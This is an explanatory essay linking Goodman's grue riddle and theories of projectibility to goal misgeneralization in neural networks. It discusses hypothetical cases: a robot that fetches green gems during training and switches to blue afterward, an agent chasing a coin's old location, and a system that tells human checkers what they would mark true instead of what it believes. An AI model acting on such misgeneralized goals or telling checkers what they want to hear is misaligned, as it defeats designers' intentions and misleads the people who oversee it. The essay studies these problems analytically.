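# Goodman's New Riddle of Induction and the Goals Networks Learn from Finite Data

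## The grue argument and what it says about learned goals

The new riddle of induction is a problem about learning from examples. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in 1946 and presented its best-known version in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when a doctor who has seen a drug work on a thousand patients expects it to work on the next. Goodman showed that any finite set of observations fits many generalizations, some of which contradict one another about unobserved cases. The observations alone give no reason to choose between them.

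Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. They train a system on a finite number of cases and hope that it has learned the goal they had in mind, but many goals fit those cases equally well and differ on others. Something other than the training cases must then determine which goal the system learns. One candidate is the system's own way of representing things, but it is hard to say whether this can favour one goal for a non-arbitrary reason.

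### Why every green emerald so far is also grue

Suppose a gemologist has examined 1,000 emeralds, found every one green, and concluded that all emeralds are green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, writes this as an argument with 1,000 premises ("Emerald 1 is green", and so on) and one conclusion. The argument seems good because each premise is an instance of the conclusion, and a generalization gains support from its instances.

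That principle has problems even with ordinary words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives two of Goodman's examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are third sons, even though the two inferences have the same form.

The emeralds make things worse. Choose some future time t, say the end of 2030, and define two new words:

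- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

The gemologist examined each of the 1,000 emeralds in her notebook before t and found it green, so each meets the first half of the definition of grue. The sentences "Emerald 1 is grue", "Emerald 2 is grue" and so on are therefore all true. By the principle that supported her first conclusion, they also support the conclusion that all emeralds are grue.

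The two conclusions, drawn from the same 1,000 observations by the same rule of inference, give conflicting predictions about any emerald dug up after t. If all emeralds are green, it will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, because a stone that nobody examined before t is grue only if it is blue. The gemologist cannot accept both generalizations, since they cannot both be true of the emeralds still to come. Grue is only one of infinitely many such words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* remarks, somebody free to pick odd enough concepts could confirm virtually anything.

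Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* if observed cases give us reason to extend it to unobserved ones. The riddle is to explain why green is projectible and grue is not. The same problem arises without invented words when we draw a curve through points on a graph. However many points there are, many curves pass through all of them and differ beyond the last one.

### No emerald changes colour

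Goodman's definition of grue does not require any emerald to change colour, though many retellings have grue emeralds turning blue at t. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), for example, defines grue as "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter". Under Goodman's definition, a stone that someone examined in 2025 and found green is grue, and in 2040 it will still be both green and grue. If all emeralds are grue, then some have been green and others blue all along, and people happened to examine the green ones first. The philosopher R. Israel compared this to drawing all the green marbles from a jar before any of the blue ones.

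The colour-changing version seems to have an easy answer: things of one kind do not all change colour at the same instant without a cause. Israel thought this made it a weaker riddle. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, disagrees, noting that Goodman himself used the colour-changing definition when he replied to the philosophers who had introduced it in 1960. Kowalenko adds that a thinker whose basic colour words were grue and bleen would notice no change at t, and so would see nothing that needed a cause. That seems logically right, but Goodman's original is still the better model for machine learning, because new cases arrive after training and the old ones do not change.

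### The symmetry between green and grue

The obvious complaint against grue is that its definition mentions a date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made roughly this complaint in 1947, arguing that induction should use purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place. A small table is enough to follow Goodman's answer.

| | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
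|---|---|---|
| A green thing is | grue | bleen |
| A blue thing is | bleen | grue |

An English speaker who reads the table from the row labels inward defines grue in terms of green, blue and the time t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would instead need to mention t to define green. She would say that a thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. Whether a word's definition mentions time therefore depends on which words the speaker started with.

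Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout Goodman's definitions produces the definitions of green and blue, word for word. So any formal virtue of green has a counterpart in grue. An English speaker might object that two green emeralds, one from before t and one from after, are the same in quality, while two grue ones are not. But the grue speaker has her own version of "same," by which the two grue emeralds match and the two green ones differ.

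Some respectable scientific concepts also mention particular times, which is another reason not to blame the date in the definition of "grue." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a concept that can figure in good cosmology.

Norton, however, thinks the symmetry proves much less than Goodman supposed, because it is perfect only if we consider nothing but the four colour words. If we add a spectrometer, the grue speaker must redefine its readings so that they too switch at t, then redefine the physics of light, and so on until she has rewritten all of science. Norton argues that the two descriptions may well then be two notations for the same facts, like descriptions of one set of light signals from two moving frames of reference in relativity theory, and that no account of induction should have to choose between them.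 Until the rewriting is complete, some facts distinguish green from grue, and a theory of induction may use them. On this view, Goodman refuted only the rule that some As being B confirms that all As are B, whatever B is.

Norton's objection has force, and it bears directly on AI because a trained system never operates in a world of only four colour words. It has particular sensors and a particular internal structure, and green and grue will almost never stand in the same relation to them. However, that difference alone is not a reason to prefer green.

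### How this differs from Hume's problem

*Again With the Grue!* (Roberts, 2014) describes two big problems about induction. The older one, from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is what good reason we have to expect a pattern in past observations to continue when logic allows it to stop. Goodman considered this a pseudo-problem. He argued that people accept the rules of deduction because the rules agree with inferences they accept, and accept the inferences because they agree with the rules. Deduction has no deeper justification than this, and he thought induction could have no better one.

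Goodman's riddle remains even if we set aside Hume's problem and grant that the future will resemble the past. All emeralds examined so far have been both green and grue, but those first examined after the cutoff date in the definition of grue cannot be both. Assuming that nature is uniform therefore doesn't help until we specify which uniformities count.

Philosophers disagree about what was new in Goodman's riddle. Norton observes that people already knew a pattern can continue in more than one way, since the economist William Stanley Jevons was collecting number patterns that suddenly break down in 1874. On Norton's reading, the new part is the symmetry argument, which threatens every possible theory for choosing among the continuations. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses instead that the riddle is about why scientists seriously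 consider some statements and never consider others that are equally supported. On this view, it is not about whether anyone can form justified expectations, which people might have to live without. For a machine that learns from data, Hume's problem is whether any regularity from training will hold later. Goodman's problem is which regularity the machine will extend, since it will extend *some* regularity whatever anyone thinks of Hume.

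### Training cases, loss and reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes inputs in some encoding, such as red, green and blue values for each pixel of an image, and produces an output, such as a label or an action. Its designers choose a set of training cases and a formula that scores the network's outputs on them. This score is called the training loss, and lower is better. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the loss. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the other chance elements of the run, so repeating the same training with a new seed can produce a different network.

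In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and receives reward, a number that comes from people or from a program called a reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this training as a search for a policy, or rule for acting, that gets as much reward as possible. High reward plays the same role in training as low loss, so "training loss" can refer to both.

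The training procedure measures a network's performance only on the training set. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on test data. Which one a training run reaches depends on chance, including the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one generalization over another that fits the data equally well.

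### Green gems and grue gems

A small example puts Goodman's argument into this setting. A simulated robot stands in a room with one green gem and one blue gem. In each episode, meaning one run from start to finish, it carries a single gem to the door. The reward is 1 for the green gem and 0 for the blue one, and the loss is 1 minus the reward. The designers run N episodes of training and then put the robot to work. Consider two goals:

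- The green goal: fetch the green gem, always.
- The grue goal: fetch the green gem in episodes 1 to N, and the blue gem after that.

A robot with the green goal and a robot with the grue goal both have a loss of 0 in every training episode, so training has no errors to correct in either. From episode N + 1 onward, the first brings green gems and the second brings blue ones. Longer training doesn't help much, because doubling the number of episodes rules out the goal that switches after episode N but not the one that switches after episode 2N.

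A gem is grue if the robot meets it during training and it is green, or meets it later and it is blue. A gem is bleen if the robot meets it during training and it is blue, or meets it later and it is green. In these terms, the grue goal is to fetch the grue gem, and the green goal is to fetch the grue gem during training and the bleen gem afterwards.

The network does need something in its input that marks the boundary. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it treats identical inputs identically, and the robot could not switch if episode N + 1 were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. But the marker need not be a clock. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "answer correctly if the pixel is red, and swap the labels otherwise" fits those photographs perfectly, and is nearly as easy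 for a network to represent as the plain rule. Real situations differ from training in countless such details. Those that differ in kind are said to lie outside the training distribution.

Calling these rules goals does not imply that the robot wants anything. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system already performs well on that goal there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. A robot's behaviour can therefore be consistent with several goals at once, and during training our robot's behaviour is consistent with both the green goal and the grue goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that runs to some cheese. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Adding conditions, such as whether the mouse would still run if it could only eat the cheese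 later, produces more possible goals, and watching the mouse run to the cheese rules out none of them.

A network can also learn a wrong goal that involves no strange switch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a goal that people specify badly from goal misgeneralization, in which the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In one well-known case, an agent was meant to get a coin but learned to go to the place where the coin had always been. Going to that place was a proxy goal that had earned the same reward, and "go to that place" is not a gruesome predicate.

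### Three questions that people run together

Faced with the robot, one can ask three different things.

1. Which generalization will the learner make?
2. Which generalization does it have reason to make?
3. Which generalization do its designers want?

Experiments can answer what a learner will do, because that is a matter of cause and effect. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the study of learned goals as predicting how an agent will behave in unfamiliar environments from a description of its training, and tests agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 such environments each. Even a perfect predictor of this kind would not solve Goodman's riddle, which *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes as the challenge of "explaining and vindicating" the habit of projecting green and not grue. An experiment can explain the habit, but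 vindicating it requires showing that it is the right one to have. The justifications philosophers have proposed include a predicate's record of past use and the naturalness of the property it picks out.

A reasonable generalization from the training episodes can also differ from the goal the designers intended. A prediction about emeralds is right or wrong depending on the color of the next one dug up. Whether the robot should fetch green gems depends on the designers' intention rather than on any fact about the gems, and the designers could as easily have intended another goal that fits the same N episodes.

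Excluding odd predicates such as grue does little to ensure that a system learns the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a system that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and whose developers reward correct answers about them. Later somebody asks it whether the sun was shining, which the developers never measured. It might report its own best guess, or it might give the answer that a human checker would mark as true. Both rules earn full reward in training even if all the feedback is accurate, but the developers want the first. Neither rule contains a date or an arbitrary switch, as grue does, so a correct theory of why green is preferable to grue could be no help in choosing between them.

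### Three tests for an answer

Any proposal for settling which generalization a learner should extend, or does extend, has to face three tests.

1. Does it pick out one generalization?
2. Does it pick the same one when somebody repeats the training with a new random seed, or presents the same information in a different encoding?
3. Is that generalization the right one?

Training loss fails the first test, as the gems show. Choosing the simplest rule looks better, and we can try it on the model of grue that Aaronson and colleagues give. Their learner receives the time t and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. It must output 1 for green and 0 for blue. The green rule outputs e. The grue rule outputs e before some time T and 1 − e from then on. A learner that prefers rules that use the fewest inputs will choose the green rule, since it needs only e, while the grue rule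 also needs t.

Now suppose we replace e with a number g that equals e before T and 1 − e from T on. The pair (t, g) carries the same information as (t, e), because either can be worked out from the other. But the grue rule now takes one input, since it just outputs g, and the green rule takes two. The same preference for few inputs now selects the grue rule, so Goodman's symmetry returns in the choice of input format. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes the world is already divided into distinguished features.

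A network's actual encoding deserves more weight than hypothetical ones only if there is some reason to favour it beyond the engineers' having used it. Cameras record red, green and blue partly because human eyes respond to light in roughly those bands, which is at least the beginning of such a reason. Without one, a preference that flips with the encoding reflects the choice of encoding. Changing the random seed is a harsher test in one way, because nobody would defend one seed as better grounded than another. If half the seeds give the green goal and half the grue goal, the network's structure does not determine which goal it learns.

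Passing the second test does not guarantee passing the third. Suppose that in all N episodes the green gem lay by the left wall, and that every network, with every seed and in every sensible encoding, learns to fetch whatever lies by the left wall. The outcome is definite and repeatable, but it is not what the designers wanted. They could rule out the left-wall goal by moving the gems around during training, but this would not rule out the grue goal.

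## What philosophers say makes a predicate projectible

Goodman's symmetry argument leaves green with no formal advantage over grue, so philosophers have looked for some other advantage. Some appeal to the learner's habits, its inborn sense of similarity, or the shape of its concepts. Others appeal to properties that really do make things alike, or to how the examined cases came to be examined. All these accounts exclude grue for people like us, but they have more difficulty excluding it for Goodman's imagined speaker, who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words.

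Goodman set a modest goal for such accounts. The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes his description of the task as "formulating rules that define the difference between valid and invalid inductive inferences." He had set Hume's problem aside, so a theory that correctly distinguished the two would satisfy him.

### Entrenchment

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman explains projectibility by how people have used a predicate in the past. People *project* a hypothesis when they adopt it after checking some of its cases but not all of them. A predicate becomes *entrenched* as people project hypotheses that contain it. "Green" has appeared in many projected hypotheses and "grue" in almost none. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, so the French word "vert" is as entrenched as "green".

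Goodman's rule applies to hypotheses that have some confirmed instances, no known counterexamples and some cases left to check. If two of them conflict and one has much better entrenched predicates, we drop the other, as long as the one we keep doesn't conflict with a hypothesis that is even better entrenched. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue conflict, and "green" is much better entrenched, so we drop the grue hypothesis. If neither of two conflicting hypotheses is better entrenched, we may project neither.

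The rule seems to forbid new concepts, since a new word has no record of past use. Goodman replied that a predicate can inherit entrenchment from a related one. Perhaps nobody has ever used the phrase "marble in bag 17", but it picks out one bagful of marbles, and people have long made predictions about bagfuls. General knowledge about bags also helps. Someone who has emptied many bags and found each one uniform in colour can draw a single blue marble from bag 17 and expect the rest to be blue. Goodman called a generalization like "each bag is uniform in colour" an *overhypothesis*.

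Scorzato thinks the theory is vague and, where it is clear, wrong. It gives no way to count past uses, so an experiment that somebody can repeat at home thousands of times a day might count for more or for less than one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. And a scientist who kept patching an old theory with exceptions would have better entrenched predicates than a rival with a simple new theory, though scientists would prefer the new theory.

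A more basic worry is that entrenchment makes the choice of green an accident. In a community that had always projected grue, Goodman's rule would drop the green hypothesis. Goodman accepted this. He thought categories become right by becoming entrenched, and that no deeper rightness explains why people entrenched them. This position is consistent and fits his view that induction needs no justification beyond agreement between rules and practice. But it means that entrenchment only reflects which predicate a community has projected, so it does not break the symmetry between the green speaker and the grue speaker.

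### An inherited sense of similarity

W. V. Quine argues in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that projectible predicates are those true of all and only the things of a kind, and that things of a kind resemble one another. Grue fails because a green emerald and a blue one are less alike than two green ones, no matter when they were found. Without a standard for what counts as alike, this account would only restate the riddle, but Quine holds that humans and other animals are born with one. A child who learns the word "yellow" from a few examples must already treat some things as more similar than others, or the child could not learn the word from them.

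Quine argued that we can trust this standard because natural selection shaped it. Animals whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions left fewer descendants. In the passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he adds that a person's inborn sense of similarity changes and multiplies as the person grows up, and that science eventually supplies standards of its own. Scorzato repeats the objection to theories of inborn hypotheses that scientists keep succeeding with concepts nobody could have been born with, such as the quark. Quine's account avoids this objection because it allows people to acquire new standards.

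But natural selection can only favor creatures for success they have already had. If t is still in the future, a creature that sorted things into grue and bleen would have made the same predictions as our ancestors, eaten the same berries, and been just as successful.

The best reply is that eyes respond to light, so an animal that sorted by grue would also need a mechanism that responds to the date and reverses the effect of the light at t. Before t this mechanism would do nothing useful, so selection would neither build nor maintain it. That is a fact about bodies, and a change of vocabulary does not alter it. The reply explains well why no animal projects grue, but it gives a reason to expect green emeralds after t only if we may rely on biology, which itself rests on induction. Quine was content with this because he did not believe that philosophers could justify science from outside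 it.

### Convex regions

In "Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI" (1990), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents things as points in a space whose axes are qualities, such as hue, brightness or weight, so that similar things lie close together. A region is *convex* if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. He proposes that the natural properties, which are the projectible ones, are convex regions.

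We can check this on emeralds by plotting hue, as a wavelength in nanometres, against the date on which somebody first examines the stone. For simplicity, let blue run from 450 to 500 and green from 500 to 550. Green at all times is then the strip of points with a hue between 500 and 550 at any date. The average of any two hues in that range is also in the range, so green is convex.

Grue is the green strip before t together with the blue strip from t on, and this region is not convex. Suppose one stone has hue 540 and is first examined a year before t, and another has hue 480 and is first examined a year after t. Both are grue. The point halfway between them has hue 510 and date t, and a stone there is green, so it is bleen rather than grue.

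Now suppose a learner has a different first axis, "grue-hue", which equals hue before t and 1,000 minus hue from t on. A stone is grue if its grue-hue lies between 500 and 550, at any date, because after t those values correspond to hues between 450 and 500. In this space grue is the plain strip, and green is the broken one:

| | Hue | Date | Grue-hue | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stone | 540 | t − 1 year | 540 | green |
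| Second stone | 520 | t + 1 year | 480 | green |
| Halfway point in the new space | 490 | t | 510 | blue |

The learner can work out hue from grue-hue and the date, so both spaces hold the same information. Convexity favours green in one space and grue in the other.

Gärdenfors can reply that an animal's senses and brain determine these axes, and that humans have no grue-hue axis. This is a good reply about humans, but it means that grue is excluded because of the axes humans have, and the convexity requirement adds no further reason to exclude it.

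Scorzato adds that convexity is both too strict and too lenient as a test of what we may project. It is too strict because good theories rely on things that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and there is no settled way to say which points lie between which for these things. It is too lenient because a crude rule with a long list of exceptions can be absurd even if all its concepts are convex.

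### Qualitative predicates

Carnap required projectible predicates to be purely qualitative because he was trying to find a criterion that does not depend on the learner. Richard Swinburne defended this requirement in 1968, defining a predicate as qualitative if we can tell whether it applies to a thing without knowing the thing's "spatial or temporal relation to a particular object, event, time, or place" (quoted in Thorn and Schurz, *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, 2024).

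This objection to "grue" is better than the objection that its definition mentions a date, because it concerns what a person must know to apply the word, not how a dictionary defines it. If an emerald is in a windowless room with no calendar and no record of the stone's history, an English speaker can tell that it is green, but a grue speaker with ordinary eyes cannot tell whether it is grue.

Thorn and Schurz show that the requirement excludes too much. "Born in France" is not qualitative, since it mentions a particular place, yet a pollster can reasonably draw a random sample of a group and estimate how many of its members were born there. Swinburne's milder rule favors qualitative predicates only when their predictions conflict with those of non-qualitative ones. But every non-qualitative predicate has a grue-like rival. One rival to "born in France" is "in the sample and born in France,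 or outside the sample and born in Spain". Neither is qualitative, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, and the pollster cannot draw a conclusion.

The requirement also lets bad predicates through. Suppose no two people have exactly the same mass, and a researcher weighs everyone in a sample. Consider the predicate "has mass m₁, or mass m₂, and so on for everyone in the sample, or is left-handed". It mentions no date or place. Everybody in the sample satisfies it, so projecting it implies that everybody else is left-handed. Carnap's defenders could restrict the rule to *simple* qualitative predicates, but they would then need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the speaker's vocabulary.

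The windowless room argument also depends on the learner's senses. If a learner's colour sensor had a built-in clock and output only "grue" or "bleen", the learner could recognize grue in the room without knowing the date, but would need the date to work out green.

### Natural properties, and why a learner should care about them

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis argued that a small minority of properties are *natural*, whatever vocabulary we use. Things that share a natural property are objectively alike, and natural properties give things their causal powers. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, and there are just enough of them to describe everything without redundancy. Mass and electric charge are the usual candidates.

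Other properties are more or less natural, depending roughly on how directly we can define them from the fundamental ones. Defining green in terms of fundamental physics takes a long definition, but defining grue takes a longer one, because it needs green, blue and a date of examination. A grue speaker can define green in terms of grue, but that does not shorten the definition of grue in terms of physics. Lewis also applied naturalness to interpreting other minds. He held that if a person's behaviour fits both the belief that emeralds are green and the belief that they are grue, we should attribute the first belief to them.

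Shamik Dasgupta objected in 2018 that this does not give anyone a reason to project natural properties. In *Dasgupta's Detonation* (2022), Sider states the objection and tries to answer it. People could organize their thinking around "shmatural" properties, which stand to natural ones as grue stands to green. They would agree that we *should* project natural properties, but add that we *shmould* project shmatural ones. Lewis's followers need to explain why "should" matters more than "shmould".

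Answering that this is just what "should" means does not help. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a similar answer to Hume, arguing that relying on induction is part of what we mean by "reasonable". But people who became more confident that the next raven would not be black each time they saw a black one could defend themselves the same way, with their own meaning of "reasonable".

Sider answers with an account of what makes a claim objective. Whether a sweet green-apple drink in a V-shaped glass is a martini is not objective, because "martini" could have covered such drinks or excluded them and done its job equally well. Whether there is lithium on Mars is objective. Someone could define "lithium-minus" as lithium that is not on Mars, but that property is far less natural than lithium. So a claim fails to be objective only if it is false under another meaning that does the same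 job and is just as natural. "Shmould" is much less natural than "should", so it doesn't keep claims about what we should do from being objective. As a positive reason to project natural properties, Sider sketches the view that many simple generalizations about them are true in our world, so looking for such generalizations tends to succeed.

A grue speaker could repeat all of this with "shmatural" in place of "natural". Sider admits this symmetry but denies that it is the kind that matters. He aims only to show that someone who believes in natural properties can reasonably go on believing in them. That seems right, though Goodman would not have allowed it. But the argument is about what a learner ought to do, and it doesn't explain how natural properties would come to influence what a learner actually does. Sider suggests that evolution can build the relevant biases into creatures like us.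 This is Quine's answer again, and it doesn't cover learners that lack our evolutionary history.

### Drawing the sample

Instead of sorting predicates into good and bad, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson asks in "Grue" (1975) how the examined cases relate to the rest. He requires that the sampled things would still have had the property if nobody had sampled them. The emeralds in the gemologist's notebook would still have been green if she had never examined them, but they would not have been grue, because a green emerald that nobody examines before t is bleen.

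A grue speaker may insist that the emeralds recorded in the notebook would still have been grue if nobody had looked at them. They would then have been blue, so she is claiming that looking at an emerald affects its color, and science counts against that. Critics complain that our confidence in this science comes from earlier inductions with ordinary predicates. That is true, but it only matters if a solution to Goodman's riddle must also solve Hume's problem of induction.

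Other invented predicates cause more trouble for Jackson's condition. An "emerose" is an emerald that somebody has observed or a rose that nobody has observed. Every observed emerose is green, and each would still have been green if nobody had observed it. Jackson's condition therefore permits the conclusion that all emeroses are green, which implies that every unobserved rose is green. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to deal with such cases. Thorn and Schurz argue that no condition of this kind will be enough, because the predicate built from exact masses also passes. Each person in that sample would have had the same mass even if nobody had weighed them.

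Their own account combines Jackson's idea with a fact about counting. Of all the possible samples of 100 from 10,000 stones, most have nearly the same proportion of green stones as the whole collection, whatever that proportion is. A random sample will therefore probably resemble the whole. The reasoning requires *domain stability*, which means roughly that the things themselves would be the same whichever sample we drew. If that holds, the reasoning applies to every *intrinsic* property, meaning one that a thing has because of how it and its parts are, regardless of anything else.

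Thorn and Schurz simulated this with 10,000 objects and random samples of 100, running a million cases for each possible frequency of a property G. On average, the sample frequency was off by a little under 0.04 when half the objects had G, and by less otherwise. They then tried a grue-like property, G\*, which an object has if it has G and is in the sample, or lacks G and is not in the sample. When all 10,000 objects have G, only the 100 in the sample have G\*, so its frequency is 100% in the sample and 1% overall, an error of 0.99.

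The two authors concede that they could have programmed the simulation the other way round, picking the G\* objects first and letting G depend on the sample. Induction would then work for G\* and fail for G. They favour G in the real world because a stone's colour does not depend on whether somebody draws it. If a grue speaker claims that grue is the intrinsic property, they reply that the disagreement is factual and one party is mistaken. This is a better answer to the symmetry argument than any based on words, but it requires the sample to be a random draw from everything the conclusion covers. Emeralds come from the mines that people happen to have opened, and if blue emeralds all lay in deeper mines, a gemologist could follow every rule and still be wrong.

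Roberts also blames the inference rather than the predicate, but sets a weaker condition on the sample. If you meet a cat in the street and know that most cats like a scratch behind the ears, you can reasonably expect that this one does, even if it wasn't chosen at random. The inference fails only if you have reason to think this cat is unusual. On this view randomness depends on what the learner knows, so a learner that knows little about its own training cases might reasonably treat them as typical even if they are not.

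#### When every case is unique

Intrinsic properties can still cause trouble, as the predicate built from masses shows. Thorn and Schurz therefore add a rule against self-defeat. Roughly, we should not project a predicate if we apply it to the sampled things on the basis of another predicate that we know is common in the sample and rare outside it. "Has one of the masses m₁, m₂ and so on" is such a predicate.

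For machine learning, the rule implies that a learner cannot tell from random sampling alone which function to extend to new inputs. Suppose a device takes a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. We test 1,000 inputs at random, and every output agrees with some function f. Another function, f\*, agrees with f on those 1,000 inputs and differs on all the others. On Thorn and Schurz's account, we may project neither "agrees with f" nor "agrees with f\*", because the tested inputs themselves identify the sample. If the outputs were 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, we would expect the pattern to continue, but Thorn and Schurz think we are entitled to expect this only if we already have justified expectations about which functions such a device is likely to compute.

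#### Natural categories and small samples

Their account is permissive. The objects with property G in the first simulation need not have anything in common, and induction about G still works. A second simulation illustrates one advantage of natural categories. Thorn and Schurz scattered a million objects around eight prototypes in a space with four quality dimensions. They then compared two ways of dividing the objects into eight categories, either cutting the space into equal slabs along the first dimension or grouping the sampled objects into clusters of similar things. With small samples, the clusters gave slightly more accurate estimates of how many objects fell into each category, but this advantage faded as the samples grew.

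This supports Quine's idea that evolution would favour animals with natural categories, since animals must often judge from a few cases. But it doesn't help against grue, because the authors chose the four dimensions, made the objects cluster in them and measured similarity along them. In a space with grue-like dimensions, the same clustering method could find different groups.

### Two proposals from 2025

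Scorzato thinks that scientists reject grue because it makes their theories more complicated, but he first has to solve a problem with measuring complexity by length. Any theory can be written as the single short law Ξ = 0, where Ξ is defined as a quantity that is zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold. A preference for short theories therefore can't favor one theory over another unless something restricts the vocabulary.

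His restriction comes from measurement. A theory must list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, and a single direct measurement must give a value with a convex range of error. A thermometer can read 20 degrees give or take one, but not "either 20 or 30, give or take one". Two formulations count as the same theory only if they are logically equivalent and the same things are measurable in both with the same precision. The complexity of a theory is the length of its shortest formulation. Scientists should drop a theory if another is simpler and at least as accurate, or more accurate and at least as simple.

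To apply this to grue, suppose somebody measures a green emerald's colour at about time t, with a slightly uncertain clock. The result is one small box in terms of hue and date, but two separate boxes in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the true time was just before t and bleen if it was just after. Grue is therefore not directly measurable, and a theory that uses it needs an extra step to define it.

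A grue speaker may answer that she has a device that detects grue directly. Scorzato replies that the device will either be less precise than a colorimeter and a clock, which makes her theory less accurate, or rely on some new physical quantity, which makes her theory longer. His argument concerns what people can build, where Goodman's symmetry fails, rather than what they can define, where it holds. However, the difference shows up only when a measurement is too close to t to tell which side it falls on, or when nobody recorded the date on which a stone was first examined. Neither problem arises for the learner that Aaronson and colleagues describe, which receives an exact time and a ready-made grue-like number g. Its engineers could trace g back to a sensor and a clock, but the learner cannot. Scorzato also assumes that brevity is valuable and tests this against choices that scientists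 agree on, so his account, even if correct, does not show that shorter theories are more likely to be true.

Another proposal from 2025 applies to predictions instead of predicates. A prediction of the form "P if and only if Q" is *arbitrary* when our reasons for believing P and our reasons for believing Q are independent. "All emeralds are grue" implies that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before t. We learn that a stone is green by looking at it and that it was examined before t from a calendar, so the prediction is arbitrary. "All emeralds are green" implies that there is a grue emerald if and only if there is one examined before t. Any evidence that a stone is grue must include the date, so this prediction is not arbitrary.

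Rewriting everything in terms of grue and bleen changes none of this, because the test concerns evidence, not words. But the result depends on the learner's senses. Thorn and Schurz describe an agent, Tamara, whose sensor reports only whether a thing is grue, and who does not know the date. She can have excellent evidence that an emerald is grue without any evidence about when she examined it, and she needs the date to work out that it is green. For her, the arbitrary prediction comes from the green hypothesis rather than the grue one. Thorn and Schurz use Tamara to argue against a related theory by the philosopher Wolfgang Freitag. They think she should still project green once she learns the date.

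The test for arbitrariness also rejects "All swans are white and two-legged", because we can confirm a swan's colour without counting its legs. A defender can accept the two halves as separate generalisations and then combine them. That seems a tolerable result, but the test's dependence on the senses is a more serious problem.

### What each account would require of a non-human learner

These philosophers wrote mostly about people, who have similar eyes and common ancestors and languages. A machine shares these with people only if somebody arranges it, so each account sets a requirement that the robot with the gems might or might not meet.

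| Account | What a non-human learner would need |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment | A record of past projections, either its own or one absorbed from people, for instance through their writing |
| Inherited similarity | A starting sense of similarity shaped by something that penalized bad predictions in the world where it will act |
| Convexity | Internal dimensions in which the intended concept is convex, and a tendency to favour convex concepts |
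| Qualitative predicates | A way to recognize the intended features that does not rely on dates, places or signs of being in training |
| Natural properties | Internal features that match properties with real causal powers, and a process that puts them there |
| Jackson's condition | Training cases that would have had the same features outside training |
| Thorn and Schurz | Training cases drawn at random from all the cases it will meet, and justified expectations if each case is unique |
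| Scorzato | A preference for short theories, with length judged by what instruments can measure directly |
| Arbitrary predictions | Separate evidence about what a thing is like and about when it was examined |

The gems meet Jackson's condition, since a green gem would have been green in a later episode too. But the relevant property for a goal is being the gem to fetch, not being green. The robot would need to know whether fetching the green gem would still have been right after training, which only its designers can tell it.

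Random sampling is also hard to arrange. The robot's designers cannot draw training episodes from next year, and once they deploy it, its surroundings may differ from the training room in ways they did not foresee. The sampling accounts help least in those situations.

*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), which considers Quine's essay from the standpoint of AI, puts the problem of natural kinds among those that AI must evade rather than solve. Evasion works well if people can test a system's predictions before relying on them, because a system with bad categories will fail the test and they can try another. But the test that separates the green goal from the grue goal begins at episode N + 1, when the robot is already at work.

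## Proofs that evidence alone cannot choose a generalization

Every philosophical account of projectibility adds something to the examined cases, such as a record of past use or a fact about how the sample arose. Probability theory shows why the cases are not enough by themselves. Suppose somebody gives probabilities to two hypotheses and then makes an observation. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, can take this form:

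odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Under both the green hypothesis and the grue hypothesis, an emerald examined before t is certain to look green. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and observing a green emerald does not change the odds between the two hypotheses. A gemologist who initially thinks the green hypothesis is 100 times as probable as the grue hypothesis will still think so after examining any number of green emeralds before t.

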